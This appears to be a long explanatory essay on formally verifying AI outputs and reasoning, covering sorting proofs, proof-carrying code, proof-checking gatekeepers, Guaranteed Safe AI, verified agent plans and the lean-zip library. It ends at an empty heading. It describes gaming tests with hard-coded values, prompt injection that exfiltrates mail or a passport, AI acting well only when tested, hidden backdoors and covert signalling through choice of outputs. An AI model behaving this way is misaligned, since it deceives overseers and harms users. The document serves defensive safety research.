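# Formal verification of AI reasoning and outputs as a route to safety: feasibility and scalability

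## What it means to check an AI's work by machine

Formal verification means proving, by logic that a machine checks step by step, that a system meets a written requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers have used it for decades on processor designs, compilers and the cores of operating systems, where one mistake can be very expensive, but rarely on other software, because the proofs take too much labour. This situation has changed because AI systems now write a large share of new code, more than people can read carefully, and also write proofs. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Xena, describes a proof of 13 million lines with which the company Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. If a machine can confirm that such work is correct, nobody has to trust the AI that produced it, and some researchers see this as a way to use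 very capable systems safely.

### Testing and proof

People usually check a program by running it on some inputs and looking at the results. Each passed test shows only that the program behaved properly on that input. As Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1970, testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist whose career has been split between testing and proof, repeats this remark but still values testing. Random testing found real bugs in software with millions of lines of code, a size at which proof had rarely been practical.

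Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created the proof software Lean, raises a further worry about AI-written code in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* He argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can fit its code to any fixed way of testing. His example is a C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks, which contained values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, write the safety of a program P as a formula:

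∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

This means that for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps never violates the requirement. A test checks only one x and one s. An attacker needs only one pair that causes a violation, so anyone relying on P needs every pair to be free of violations. A real computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so checking them all is possible in principle, but not in practice, because n is in the billions.

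A proof usually avoids checking every case individually by using an invariant, a property that holds in every starting state, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out any violation of the specification. For example, a program might keep a bank balance and refuse any withdrawal larger than the balance. If the balance is not negative at the start, no deposit or withdrawal can make it negative, so it never falls below zero. Each check concerns one state or one step, and mathematical induction extends the result to runs of any length.

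### A sorting function, specified and proved

A proof needs a definite statement to prove. For a program, that statement is its specification, a precise description in a formal language of what the program must do or must never do. Writing a specification is harder than it looks, even for a task as simple as sorting a list of numbers.

Suppose somebody asks an AI for a sorting function and specifies that, for every input list, the output list is in ascending order. A function that throws its input away and returns the empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof takes a line, and it is a perfectly good proof. *Week 9*, a chapter of a course on programming in Lean, therefore adds that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. (That condition would not do by itself either, since a function that returns its input untouched meets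 it.)

Loose wording brings the trouble back. "The same numbers appear in the input and the output" sounds like a rearrangement, yet a function that turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 satisfies it. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial for the verification language F*, starts from this weak version on purpose and repairs it by counting. The finished specification has two clauses, for every list L:

- each number in sort(L) is less than or equal to the one after it;
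- for every number x, sort(L) contains x exactly as many times as L does.

Insertion sort is a simple program that meets both. Given an empty list, it returns the empty list. Given a list with first number h and remainder t, it sorts t and then inserts h into the result just before the first number at least as large as h, or at the end if there is none. Given 3, 1, 2, it sorts the remainder 1, 2 and then puts 3 at the end.

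The proof uses two lemmas. The first is that inserting x into any list adds one x and changes no other count. The second is that inserting x into an ordered list leaves it ordered. If the list is empty, the result is x alone. Otherwise, let h be the first number in the list. If x is at most h, x goes in front, and every number after it is at least h and so at least x. If x is greater than h, h stays in front and x is inserted into the rest. The rest is still ordered because the second lemma already holds for shorter lists, and by the first lemma it contains only its old numbers and x, all of which are at least h.

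The rest of the proof is by induction on the length of the list. Given an empty list, the program returns an empty list, which satisfies both clauses. Now assume that the program correctly sorts every list of length n. Given a list of length n + 1, it sorts n of the numbers, correctly by assumption, and then inserts the remaining one. By the lemmas, the result is in order and has the right counts. The program is therefore correct for lists of every length, and the whole proof takes a few dozen lines of Lean.

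Lean is a proof assistant, as are Rocq and Isabelle. People or programs write proofs in it, and it checks them. Most of the code in a proof assistant only helps with the writing. Whether a proof is accepted depends on a small part called the kernel, which, according to Lean's reference manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms". A proof term spells out the full argument as applications of logical rules. For the sorting proof, the kernel confirms that the argument covers the empty list, that the induction step derives the claim about h followed by t from the claim about t, and that each lemma has a proof and fits where it is used. If the author leaves out the case where x is greater than h, the kernel rejects the proof.

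The kernel does not check whether the two clauses capture what anybody meant by sorting. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the *Software Foundations* textbooks, warns students that they can prove a program meets its specification but not that they have the right specification. To make a mistake in the specification less likely, the chapter defines "in order" twice, once by comparing neighbouring numbers and once by comparing the numbers at any two positions in the list, and proves the definitions equivalent.

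A specification that demands too much tends to fail when someone tries to prove it. For example, Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that allows zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but a sound kernel will reject any purported proof of it. A specification that demands too little, like the first attempt at sorting, can be proved without revealing the mistake.

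Spelling out every step is tedious, so many verification tools pass the routine ones to an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. To prove a claim, the tool gives the solver the known facts and the claim's negation. If they cannot all hold, the claim follows from the facts. In the tutorial for F*, the solver proves the empty-list case of a sorting proof unaided, and it proves the induction step once the author has cited three lemmas. However, solvers can fail on true claims for trivial reasons. Donaldson notes that renaming identifiers or reordering assertions can break a proof that worked the day before.

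### Why an untrusted author can supply the proof

The sorting proof doesn't explain how its author found the two lemmas. Finding a proof is a search, and it can take a long time. Donaldson reports that the human-written proof for seL4, an operating-system core of 8,700 lines, came to about 200,000 lines with its supporting material. Small differences in wording can also affect how hard a proof is, even when the definitions are equivalent. In *Insertion Sort*, the lemma about order is easy to prove from the definition that uses neighbours but difficult to prove from the one that uses any two positions.

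The mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would settle every mathematical statement, but as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts, Gödel, Church and Turing showed that this was impossible. Kang and Kim derive the corresponding limit for safety, showing that under mild conditions no procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. A particular program may still have a proof of safety, and engineers can write the program with a proof in mind from the start.

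Checking a proof always ends with a yes or a no, because a proof is finite and each of its steps either follows from a rule or does not. In Kang and Kim's notation, "σ is provable" has the form ∃p Prf(p, σ), "there is a p that is a proof of σ", and a single such p is enough to settle it. Checking can still take a lot of computing power. The mathematician at Xena who tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines ran out of memory and needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

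Since acceptance depends only on the proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) turned this into a protocol for running programs from untrusted sources. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the sender supplies the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's machine checks the proof once, with a small and fast validator, and can then run the code any number of times without further safety checks. Tampering with the code or the proof in transit usually makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy. Research still uses the idea. For example, *Keel* (2026) places a verified proof checker inside the Linux kernel.

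An AI can take the stranger's place. Donaldson argues that its errors then waste time and computing power but cannot get a false proof accepted, as long as the checker works correctly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical problems, works this way. Its makers write the statement of a conjecture in Lean and treat whatever the AI submits as hostile. A tool called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves the identical statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes a fresh check by the kernel. The Lean manual recommends the same tool and, for the purpose of checking, groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones.

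A better AI finds more proofs within a given budget, but its failure to find a proof still does not show that none exists. Kang and Kim prove that any computable search that stops after a set number of attempts will return "no" for infinitely many statements that have proofs, even if the model behind it was trained on every proof ever written. A system that requires proofs will therefore reject some things that are safe. A second neural network cannot just take over the checking, because, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, using a neural critic as a checker does not make it sound.

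### What still has to be right

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. For the sorting function, it includes the two-clause specification, the consistency of Lean's logic, the kernel (in which Lean's developers repaired several errors in 2026) and the computer that runs the check. *Trust*, a chapter of a guide to Lean's proof checking, distinguishes trust in a proof about a program from trust in the executable file. The proof concerns the program as Lean's logic represents it, so anyone who relies on the running version must also trust the compilers that translate it into machine code.

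*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a proof about a program as a proof about that program running in an assumed environment, which consists of the libraries it calls and the outside data it reads and changes. If a library behaves differently from the assumption, the proof is still valid but the program may still fail. Kang and Kim give four conditions for a safety proof to make a deployed system safe: the checker must accept only genuine proofs, the logic must be consistent, the definitions must express what people mean by safety, and the mathematical description must match the system in use. More mathematics can help with the checker and, up to a point, the logic. Judging whether the definitions and the description are adequate requires knowing what people want and what the world is like.

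### The network, its reasoning and its output

"Verifying an AI" can mean quite different things. The most direct is to prove something about the neural network itself, that is, about the function its weights compute. *BlockCert* (2025) describes the usual aim as robustness or safety under changes to the input, for example that no change to an image below a stated size alters the label the network gives it. Such a proof covers the network's behavior on all the inputs in question before anyone uses it. Existing tools can produce these proofs for moderately sized models by combining SMT solving with bounds on the values that can arise inside the network. They also need the property to be written as a formula, which can be done for a limit on pixel changes but, so far, not for honesty.

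A checker can also examine the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. *Pramana* (2026) surveys such systems, including VeriCoT, which tests written reasoning for logical consistency, typically with an SMT solver. Passing the test guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises as translated into logic. The test does not catch false premises, and it may miss bad translations. The model may also have reached its answer in a different way from the one it wrote down.

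The remaining option is to verify the network's outputs rather than the network itself. Verifying code guarantees that the program meets its specification on every input, and verifying a mathematical proof guarantees that the theorem holds as stated. Verifying a plan for action in the physical world also requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how actions affect the surroundings, and the guarantee extends only to what that model allows. None of these guarantees covers the AI's aims or its next output, which needs its own proof. An AI that meant harm could still produce an output that satisfies the specification, so the check protects only against harm that the specification rules out.

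### The question in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether developers should steer AI toward outputs or reasoning that a machine can check in this way, and about how far such checking extends beyond examples the size of a sorting function. One proposal is to let powerful AI act only through a gatekeeper, a simple checker that lets an output through only with a valid proof. People could then rely on what the physicist Max Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, calls "a little proof checker". De Moura's priority is for AI to rebuild the software that everything else depends on, such as cryptography, compilers and databases, with proofs attached. A third group wants AI to reason in a form that a checker can follow, as in *ProofSketcher* (2026), where a language model writes the outline of an argument and a trusted kernel turns it into steps that need proof. Sceptics reply that real programs change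 too fast for their proofs to be kept up to date, an objection that Donaldson traces to DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis in 1979. They also argue that the gravest dangers from AI arise where nobody can write an adequate specification or world model.

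## The case for letting AI act only through a proof check

The strongest advocates of a gatekeeper expect some powerful AI to be hostile. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) therefore conclude in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only protection worth relying on, and that people should presume any system without a proof is unsafe.

### From "unproved" to "unsafe"

Language models can already write code, plan attacks and deceive people. Later systems will be able to do at least as much, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect them to match the best human hackers. They also assume that somebody will use such a system to cause harm, however careful the leading companies are. When Meta gave academics access to a language model in 2023, its weights leaked within a week, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. In their view, training a model to behave well doesn't solve the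 problem, because it only makes bad behaviour rarer, and an adversary can search for prompts that still produce it. But no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is impossible. In a 2023 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that trying to avoid harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary.

So far this shows only that proofs would be useful. To show that nothing else will do, Tegmark and Omohundro turn to Gödel's completeness theorem, a result about first-order logic that is distinct from his incompleteness theorems. Let T be a set of axioms describing a system, and let φ be the claim that the system is safe. A model of T is any structure that satisfies the axioms. According to the theorem, if φ is true in every model of T, then φ has a proof from T. Therefore:

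if T does not prove φ, then φ is false in at least one model of T.

Even the largest computers have finitely many states, they argue, so a safety property that has no proof must have some way of failing. A powerful AI may well find that failure, and a malicious one will exploit it.

This is correct for a machine that T describes completely. Axioms can describe a finite structure so precisely that only copies of it satisfy them. The model in which φ fails is then the machine itself, so some real sequence of steps leads to a violation.

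A system may be safe even if nobody has proved it safe. The theorem is about whether a proof exists, and most programs have no known proof because nobody has looked for one.

The argument gets weaker again when φ is about harm to people. The axioms then have to cover sensors, networks and human operators, and they will leave much unspecified. A model in which φ fails may be a world that the axioms permit but that differs from ours. In that case the missing proof points to a gap in the axioms, and the system itself may or may not be flawed.

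An adversary also has to find the flaw. A thief could in principle open an encrypted file by guessing the key, but a 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far more than any computer could try. So instead of proving that a break is impossible, cryptographers usually prove that anyone who could break the system efficiently could also solve a problem they believe to be hard. Tegmark and Omohundro hold up cryptography as the standard of rigour they want, so they can hardly demand that every violation be strictly impossible.

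The remaining argument is that a system should be presumed unsafe until it is proved safe, which seems reasonable where the stakes are high enough. Researchers keep finding serious holes in software as basic as Secure Shell, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. The owner of an unproved system cannot tell whether it has no flaws or attackers just haven't found them yet, and this uncertainty matters more as attackers get better at searching. Tegmark and Omohundro write only that malicious AI is "very likely" to find the vulnerabilities. In *Return of the Theorem*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer (2026) applies the same rule to present-day AI agents, which act by calling software tools. He wants people to treat an agent's actions as guilty until proven innocent.

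Kang and Kim's results imply that such a rule will sometimes block things that are safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm for certifying the safety of highly expressive AI systems can be infallible, complete and tractable. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) shows, under strict definitions, that if a system never makes a false claim and people rely on that, there are problems that a human can easily and provably solve but the system cannot. Neither result rules out a gatekeeper, because a gatekeeper doesn't have to approve everything that is safe.

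Critics of the step from "proved" to "safe" include people who fear superintelligence just as much. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No" because any proof about the real world may rest on a wrong idea of how the world works. Tegmark and Omohundro try to narrow this gap by extending proofs down to the hardware. They imagine chips that run only code carrying a proof, and "provable contracts", secure devices that check a formal condition before a drone flies or a laboratory machine starts. They would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then add the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. Regulation would resemble drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce it automatically.

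### How the gatekeeper works

The simplest gatekeeper applies Necula's protocol for untrusted code to an AI's output. People give the AI a problem and a specification, the AI returns a solution with a proof, and the gatekeeper releases the solution only if the proof is valid. If it isn't, the AI can try again. Tegmark and Omohundro let the AI write the solution and the proof, but never the checker. They point out that a 300-line Python program can check proofs written in the language Metamath, in time proportional to the length of the proof.

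For an agent that acts many times, somebody also has to decide what each proof must establish. If the agent chose the statement to prove, it could choose an easy one. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) instead have the gatekeeper, which they call the Airlock, derive the statement from a contract that the parties have signed, a model of what each tool can do, and the part of the current situation that the agent can see.

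Let C(s) mean that state s complies with the contract. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call with input i that begins in state s can pass through or end in state s′. The agent sees only a view v of the state. Before the call runs, it has to prove that every active state s which looks like v and complies with the contract satisfies both of these conditions:

- ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′)): every state that the model allows during the call complies with the contract;
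- ∃s′ D(i, s, s′): the model allows at least one state.

Without the second condition, a call that the model did not cover would pass, since "every allowed state complies" is trivially true when there are no allowed states. The proof also has to hold for every s that looks like v, so the agent can't rely on guesses about facts hidden from it.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a rating of at least 7, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The agency earns a commission from one hotel, so the agent tries to book it. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement to prove is false and the Airlock refuses the call. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the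 first answer on record. It then books another hotel, rated 8, for 900 euros. Later it reads an email telling it to send the passport to an unknown address and tries to do so, but the Airlock refuses that call too. The Airlock can refuse both calls without detecting the commission or the trick in the email.

The session is invented, but Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the contract holds at every moment for every possible agent, including a malicious one. Prices and bookings can change while the agent is writing its proof, so the proof must remain valid after up to n further updates of the state. The Airlock discards the request if more than n updates have occurred.

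None of the assumptions is about the agent, but one is that the tool models are accurate. If the model of the booking tool left out a cancellation fee, the agent could prove that a booking stays within budget and the family could still overspend. An approved output can also carry more information than the task requires. If a thousand plans meet the specification, the AI can convey about ten bits of information to someone who knows the code by choosing among them. If only one solution meets the specification, this channel almost disappears, because the AI can only give the answer or withhold it.

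### Extracting what a network has learned

A gatekeeper checks each output of a deployed neural network. Tegmark would prefer not to deploy the network at all. In *Provably Safe AI*, from November 2025, he proposes using neural networks for learning and then turning what they have learned into ordinary code with a proof, so that only the code runs. He remarks that if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, nobody would have him steer the rocket. They would ask for the algorithm as a program and verify it.

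Tegmark and Omohundro think this is possible because a neural network's main advantage is in how it learns. Its output changes smoothly with its weights, so training can follow a gradient, improving the result in small steps. A search through all possible Python programs has no gradient to follow. Once training is over, this advantage no longer matters, and conventional software might run the same algorithm just as fast.

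They describe two ways to extract the algorithm. A language model could write down what it knows, as a physicist writes down the law of a thrown ball's motion. They concede that this might require human-level intelligence, in which case the method would arrive too late to make the first such systems safe. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's weights and activity to work out which algorithms they implement, an approach from the field of mechanistic interpretability. They suggest, among other exercises, training a network to sort lists and then recovering a sorting algorithm from the network alone.

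Nobody knows how much of a large model's knowledge could be turned into programs this way. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows with intelligence, from cats, which cannot code, to people, who can put a modest fraction of what they know into programs, to a superintelligence, which could export far more. He reports that AI systems, given a formal specification, produced code and a valid proof in 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and in 27% in Lean. These results are encouraging for writing verified programs, but they aren't evidence for the conjecture, because a person had already written the specification for each task. Nobody has a specification for some of what networks learn, such as how to translate French.

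### Guaranteed Safe AI

It may be easier to write down how the world works than how to act well in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write out how a strong player chooses moves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to explain why it focuses on modelling the world and leaves the AI itself opaque. The paper treats the proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro, who are among its co-authors, as one of a larger family of approaches.

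The name covers any AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that establishes how far the AI, or a particular output, satisfies the specification according to the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover roads, weather, other vehicles and pedestrians, and the specification would contain traffic rules and limits on physical harm.

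Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. A developer could also plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. If a car drives a million miles without help from a test driver, we can infer that it fails less than about once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Conditions might change if human drivers grow used to self-driving cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues worry most about an AI that recognises signs of a test and behaves well only when it sees them. More tests of the same sort would add very little assurance about such an AI.

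They would keep testing, and they recommend a portfolio of cheap and expensive methods. They use bridges as an example of what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The guarantee need not be a proof that harm is impossible. Let π be the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Given a state of the world and an action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. A typical guarantee then has this form:

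for every distribution p that the model allows, the probability of harm under p and π is at most ε.

The model uses a set because nobody can justify a single probability for some things, especially human behaviour. Suppose the model gives a range for how often a pedestrian steps into the road, from zero to one in 100 crossings, and the car fails to stop for one such pedestrian in 1,000. The verifier has to use the worst figure in the range, which gives an upper bound of one collision in 100,000 crossings. A vague model can still support a true guarantee, provided its range includes the actual rate (in formal methods, such a model is called a sound overapproximation).

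Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: learned causal models, tested against models made by people; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws; 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
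| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: a pool of human judges; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic with neural networks standing for some human concepts; 5: parts that AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–2: ad hoc or standard tests | 3–5: randomised tests and automated attacks; 6–7: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 8: a search with a known measure of what it has not covered; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, including a full proof; 10: such a bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

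A system can combine different levels, for example a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The travel contract has a specification at about level 3 and a verifier at level 9. The definition is broad enough to raise a doubt about the name, because it includes guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computing, which give no bound when someone has to make a decision. However, Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

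Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the world model may be wrong. If its probability of being wrong at each step is at most δ, and the verifier has proved the AI safe for n steps according to the model, the real probability of staying safe is at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. They therefore suggest approving an AI for limited periods and monitoring whether events still fit the model. If they don't, a simpler trusted controller takes over, because shutting the system off could itself be dangerous, for example in a moving car.

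One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down, so that regulators and the public can dispute them. That seems right, although writing down an assumption does not make it true. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity shows that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because such an AI might have an accurate model in its weights that no person could audit and no verifier could search.

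### Agents that must prove their plans safe

Most of these difficulties shrink when the AI acts only inside software, because engineers can describe a mail server far more completely than a street. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (*ACM Queue*, 2025) describes an assistant with two tools, one that fetches mail and one that sends it. The user asks for a summary of the day's messages, one of which contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address without telling the user. An ordinary agent reads the message, obeys it and shows the user a harmless-looking summary that omits the message. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text.

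Meijer's first defence is to make the AI write its whole plan before any tool runs. The plan for this request has three steps: fetch the mail and store it under a name, summarise whatever has that name, and return the summary. The plan is already fixed when the malicious message arrives, so nothing in the message can add a step to it.

But the bad instruction may arrive earlier. It could be hidden in the description of the mail tool, which the AI reads while planning, or the user could include it in the request. The AI then writes a plan with an extra step that sends the summary to the outside address. To stop this, Meijer adds a policy that no data may flow from a source (the result of fetching mail) to a sink (the body of a message to anyone outside the company).

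The checker treats the plan as a small program and traces where each value goes. The fetched mail goes into the summary, and the summary goes into the body of the outgoing message, which is addressed to someone outside the company's domain. That path is forbidden, so the checker rejects the plan before the assistant fetches any mail. Intent is not an input to the check, so it would also reject a summary that the user wanted to send to an outside lawyer.

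In this example the AI supplies only the plan, and an off-the-shelf analysis tool checks it. That is enough for a rule about data flow. For requirements that a tool cannot check alone, Meijer suggests theorem provers, and he shows how easily a requirement can be wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the agent plans to delete every file ending in ".txt". This plan satisfies a specification that requires only that the two files be gone afterwards. The specification also needs a frame condition, a clause requiring every other file to stay as it was.

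Meijer had no measurements of how planning in advance affects an agent's usefulness. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, have since provided some. Their agent writes each plan as a graph of steps and conditions, and the verifier in Dafny tests it against formal rules before any tool runs. In one example a customer wants to cancel an airline reservation. The AI plans to look up the booking, work out its age, and cancel if it is less than a day old. This respects the airline's 24-hour limit, but the airline also requires a check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip:

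for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and returned "no flights flown".

No step in the plan makes this check, so the verifier rejects the plan and sends the AI the rule that the plan failed. The AI can try up to eight times to repair the plan. A separate monitor examines each tool call as the plan runs, in case the agent departs from it.

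He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models and recorded no violations. Other safeguards allowed some violations in every comparison. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model, the agent completed 88% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, against 56% for the best alternative. The checks raised the cost of each airline task from about 32 cents to 80. On a harder set of tasks involving files and documents, the same model completed 18.6% with the checks, all without breaking a rule. Without any checks, it completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule.

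The monitor prevented more violations than the proofs about plans did. When He and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time, verifying the plans reduced one model's violations on the airline tasks from 13 to 10 and another's from 27 to 24, and the monitor eliminated the rest. A verified plan also gives the agent a safe way to continue after the monitor has blocked a call, and it can cover future duties, such as reading a file back after writing it, which no check on the current call can enforce.

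Each set of tasks needed between 24 and 41 rules, which took a few hours to write. An AI drafted the rules and people corrected them. While auditing the results, He and colleagues found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left out others, and they fixed both problems. Their count of zero covers only what the rules forbid. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists mistaken specifications as one of several weak points, along with inaccurate models and safeguards that block a single unsafe action without ensuring that the whole task is safe.

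## The case for using AI to write proved software

A gatekeeper has to check whatever an AI proposes to do, including actions in settings that nobody can describe completely. A more modest proposal is to use an unverified AI only to write software that comes with a proof. Engineers can specify software more precisely than almost anything else, and a proof about a program remains valid after the AI that wrote the program is gone. Supporters base their case on the amount of code AI writes, so they need not assume that the AI is hostile.

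### More code than people can read

When de Moura published *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* in February 2026, Google and Microsoft were reporting that AI wrote 25–30% of their new code. Some programmers had stopped reading AI-written code. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy: "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore." Karpathy took more care over code that mattered to him, but careful reading isn't enough to catch every bug. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of review and exposed the private communications of millions of people.

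De Moura also worries that someone could corrupt an AI's training data so that it puts subtle security holes, designed to pass the usual tests, into every program it writes. A specification is a defence against this because people can decide what counts as correct without relying on that AI. For the same reason, de Moura wants the checker to be independent of the company that sells the AI.

He also suggests a shortcut for writing specifications, which is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. Insertion sort, for example, is easy to understand but slow on long lists. An AI could write a faster, more complicated function and prove that, for every list L, fast(L) = insertion_sort(L). A person would then need to read only the slow version.

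Work has begun on some of the basic software that de Moura wants rebuilt with proofs. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers are verifying parts of the company's cryptographic library. AI helps with the proofs, and experts remain responsible for the important specifications. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a joint project with the messaging service Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation to verify Signal's protocol and the code that implements it. Tegmark is interested in gatekeepers, but he evidently supports the more modest plan too.

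### When a proof is worth its price

In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that engineers have rarely used proofs because, for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of removing them by proof. The proof of seL4 took 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of code. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

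Suppose a company has a 10,000-line program whose remaining bugs will cost £500,000 on average. At seL4's rate, a proof would take about 5,000 working days. At £600 a day, that is £3 million, so the company would lose less money by leaving the bugs in. If AI cuts the cost of the proof to £100,000, it is worth buying.

However, the company may not bear the whole loss. Kleppmann points out that part of the cost of bugs is an externality, borne by users instead of the developer. If users bear £450,000 of the loss in this example, the proof saves the company only £50,000, and it still has no reason to pay £100,000. Cheap proofs may therefore not be enough unless customers insist on them or the law makes developers liable. Kleppmann is more optimistic and expects verification to become mainstream. He suspects that the main obstacle will soon be cultural, because people haven't noticed how practical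 verification has become. He accepts that writing specifications will still take human expertise, but considers it far quicker than writing proofs by hand.

AI may also make unfixed bugs more dangerous. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, a post by Galois, a company that works on formal verification, reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar models and need only one good bug, while defenders have to find them all. Galois concludes that defenders can't win by patching. The Firefox figures don't establish this, since each fix also leaves attackers with one fewer bug. The argument is stronger for components such as access control, where one proof can rule out a whole class of attacks.

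### lean-zip

A compression library called lean-zip shows what AI could already do by early 2026. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, convert zlib, a library that countless programs use to make data smaller. Claude wrote a readable version in Lean, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then stated and proved several properties, of which this is the main one:

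for every file d smaller than 2³⁰ bytes and every compression level ℓ, decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d.

In other words, compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. The limit of 2³⁰ bytes, about one gigabyte, comes from the way the proof was done, not from compression itself. Proofs about a program are easier if the program is sure to stop, and one way to ensure this is to give it a fixed number of steps, known as fuel. Claude chose a size limit that ensured the fuel would be enough. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

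People had proved such a theorem before. For a doctoral thesis, Senjak (2018) wrote a compressor for Deflate, the format at the core of zlib, and proved in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) that decompression reverses it. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and needed little human guidance for its proof.

A useless program could satisfy the theorem. If compress and decompress both return their input unchanged, the original always comes back, but no file gets smaller. The theorem alone also doesn't imply that other programs can read lean-zip's files, and part of the evidence that they can comes from the tests. Finally, the theorem covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, whereas an attacker can send a file that no compressor produced.

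In April 2026 Gopinathan tested lean-zip on such files (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, because an AI that knew the code had proofs might give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software many altered inputs, for about 19 hours. More than 105 million runs turned up no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, although zlib has had such errors for decades. This is partly due to the Lean language itself, which prevents many memory errors even in programs without proofs.

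Claude found two faults, both outside what the proofs cover. lean-zip's archive reader, which has no theorems proved about it, takes the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and requests that much memory. A 156-byte archive whose header lists a size of several exabytes crashes the program.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n, but a 64-bit number can't be larger than 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n has that value, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and may read far more into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Every version of Lean up to then had this bug, and it could affect programs whose own proofs were valid. Such a bug would matter most in Lean's proof checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes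 a second version of the checker written in Rust, whose compiler and runtime are unlikely to share a bug with Lean's.

### Making proved code faster

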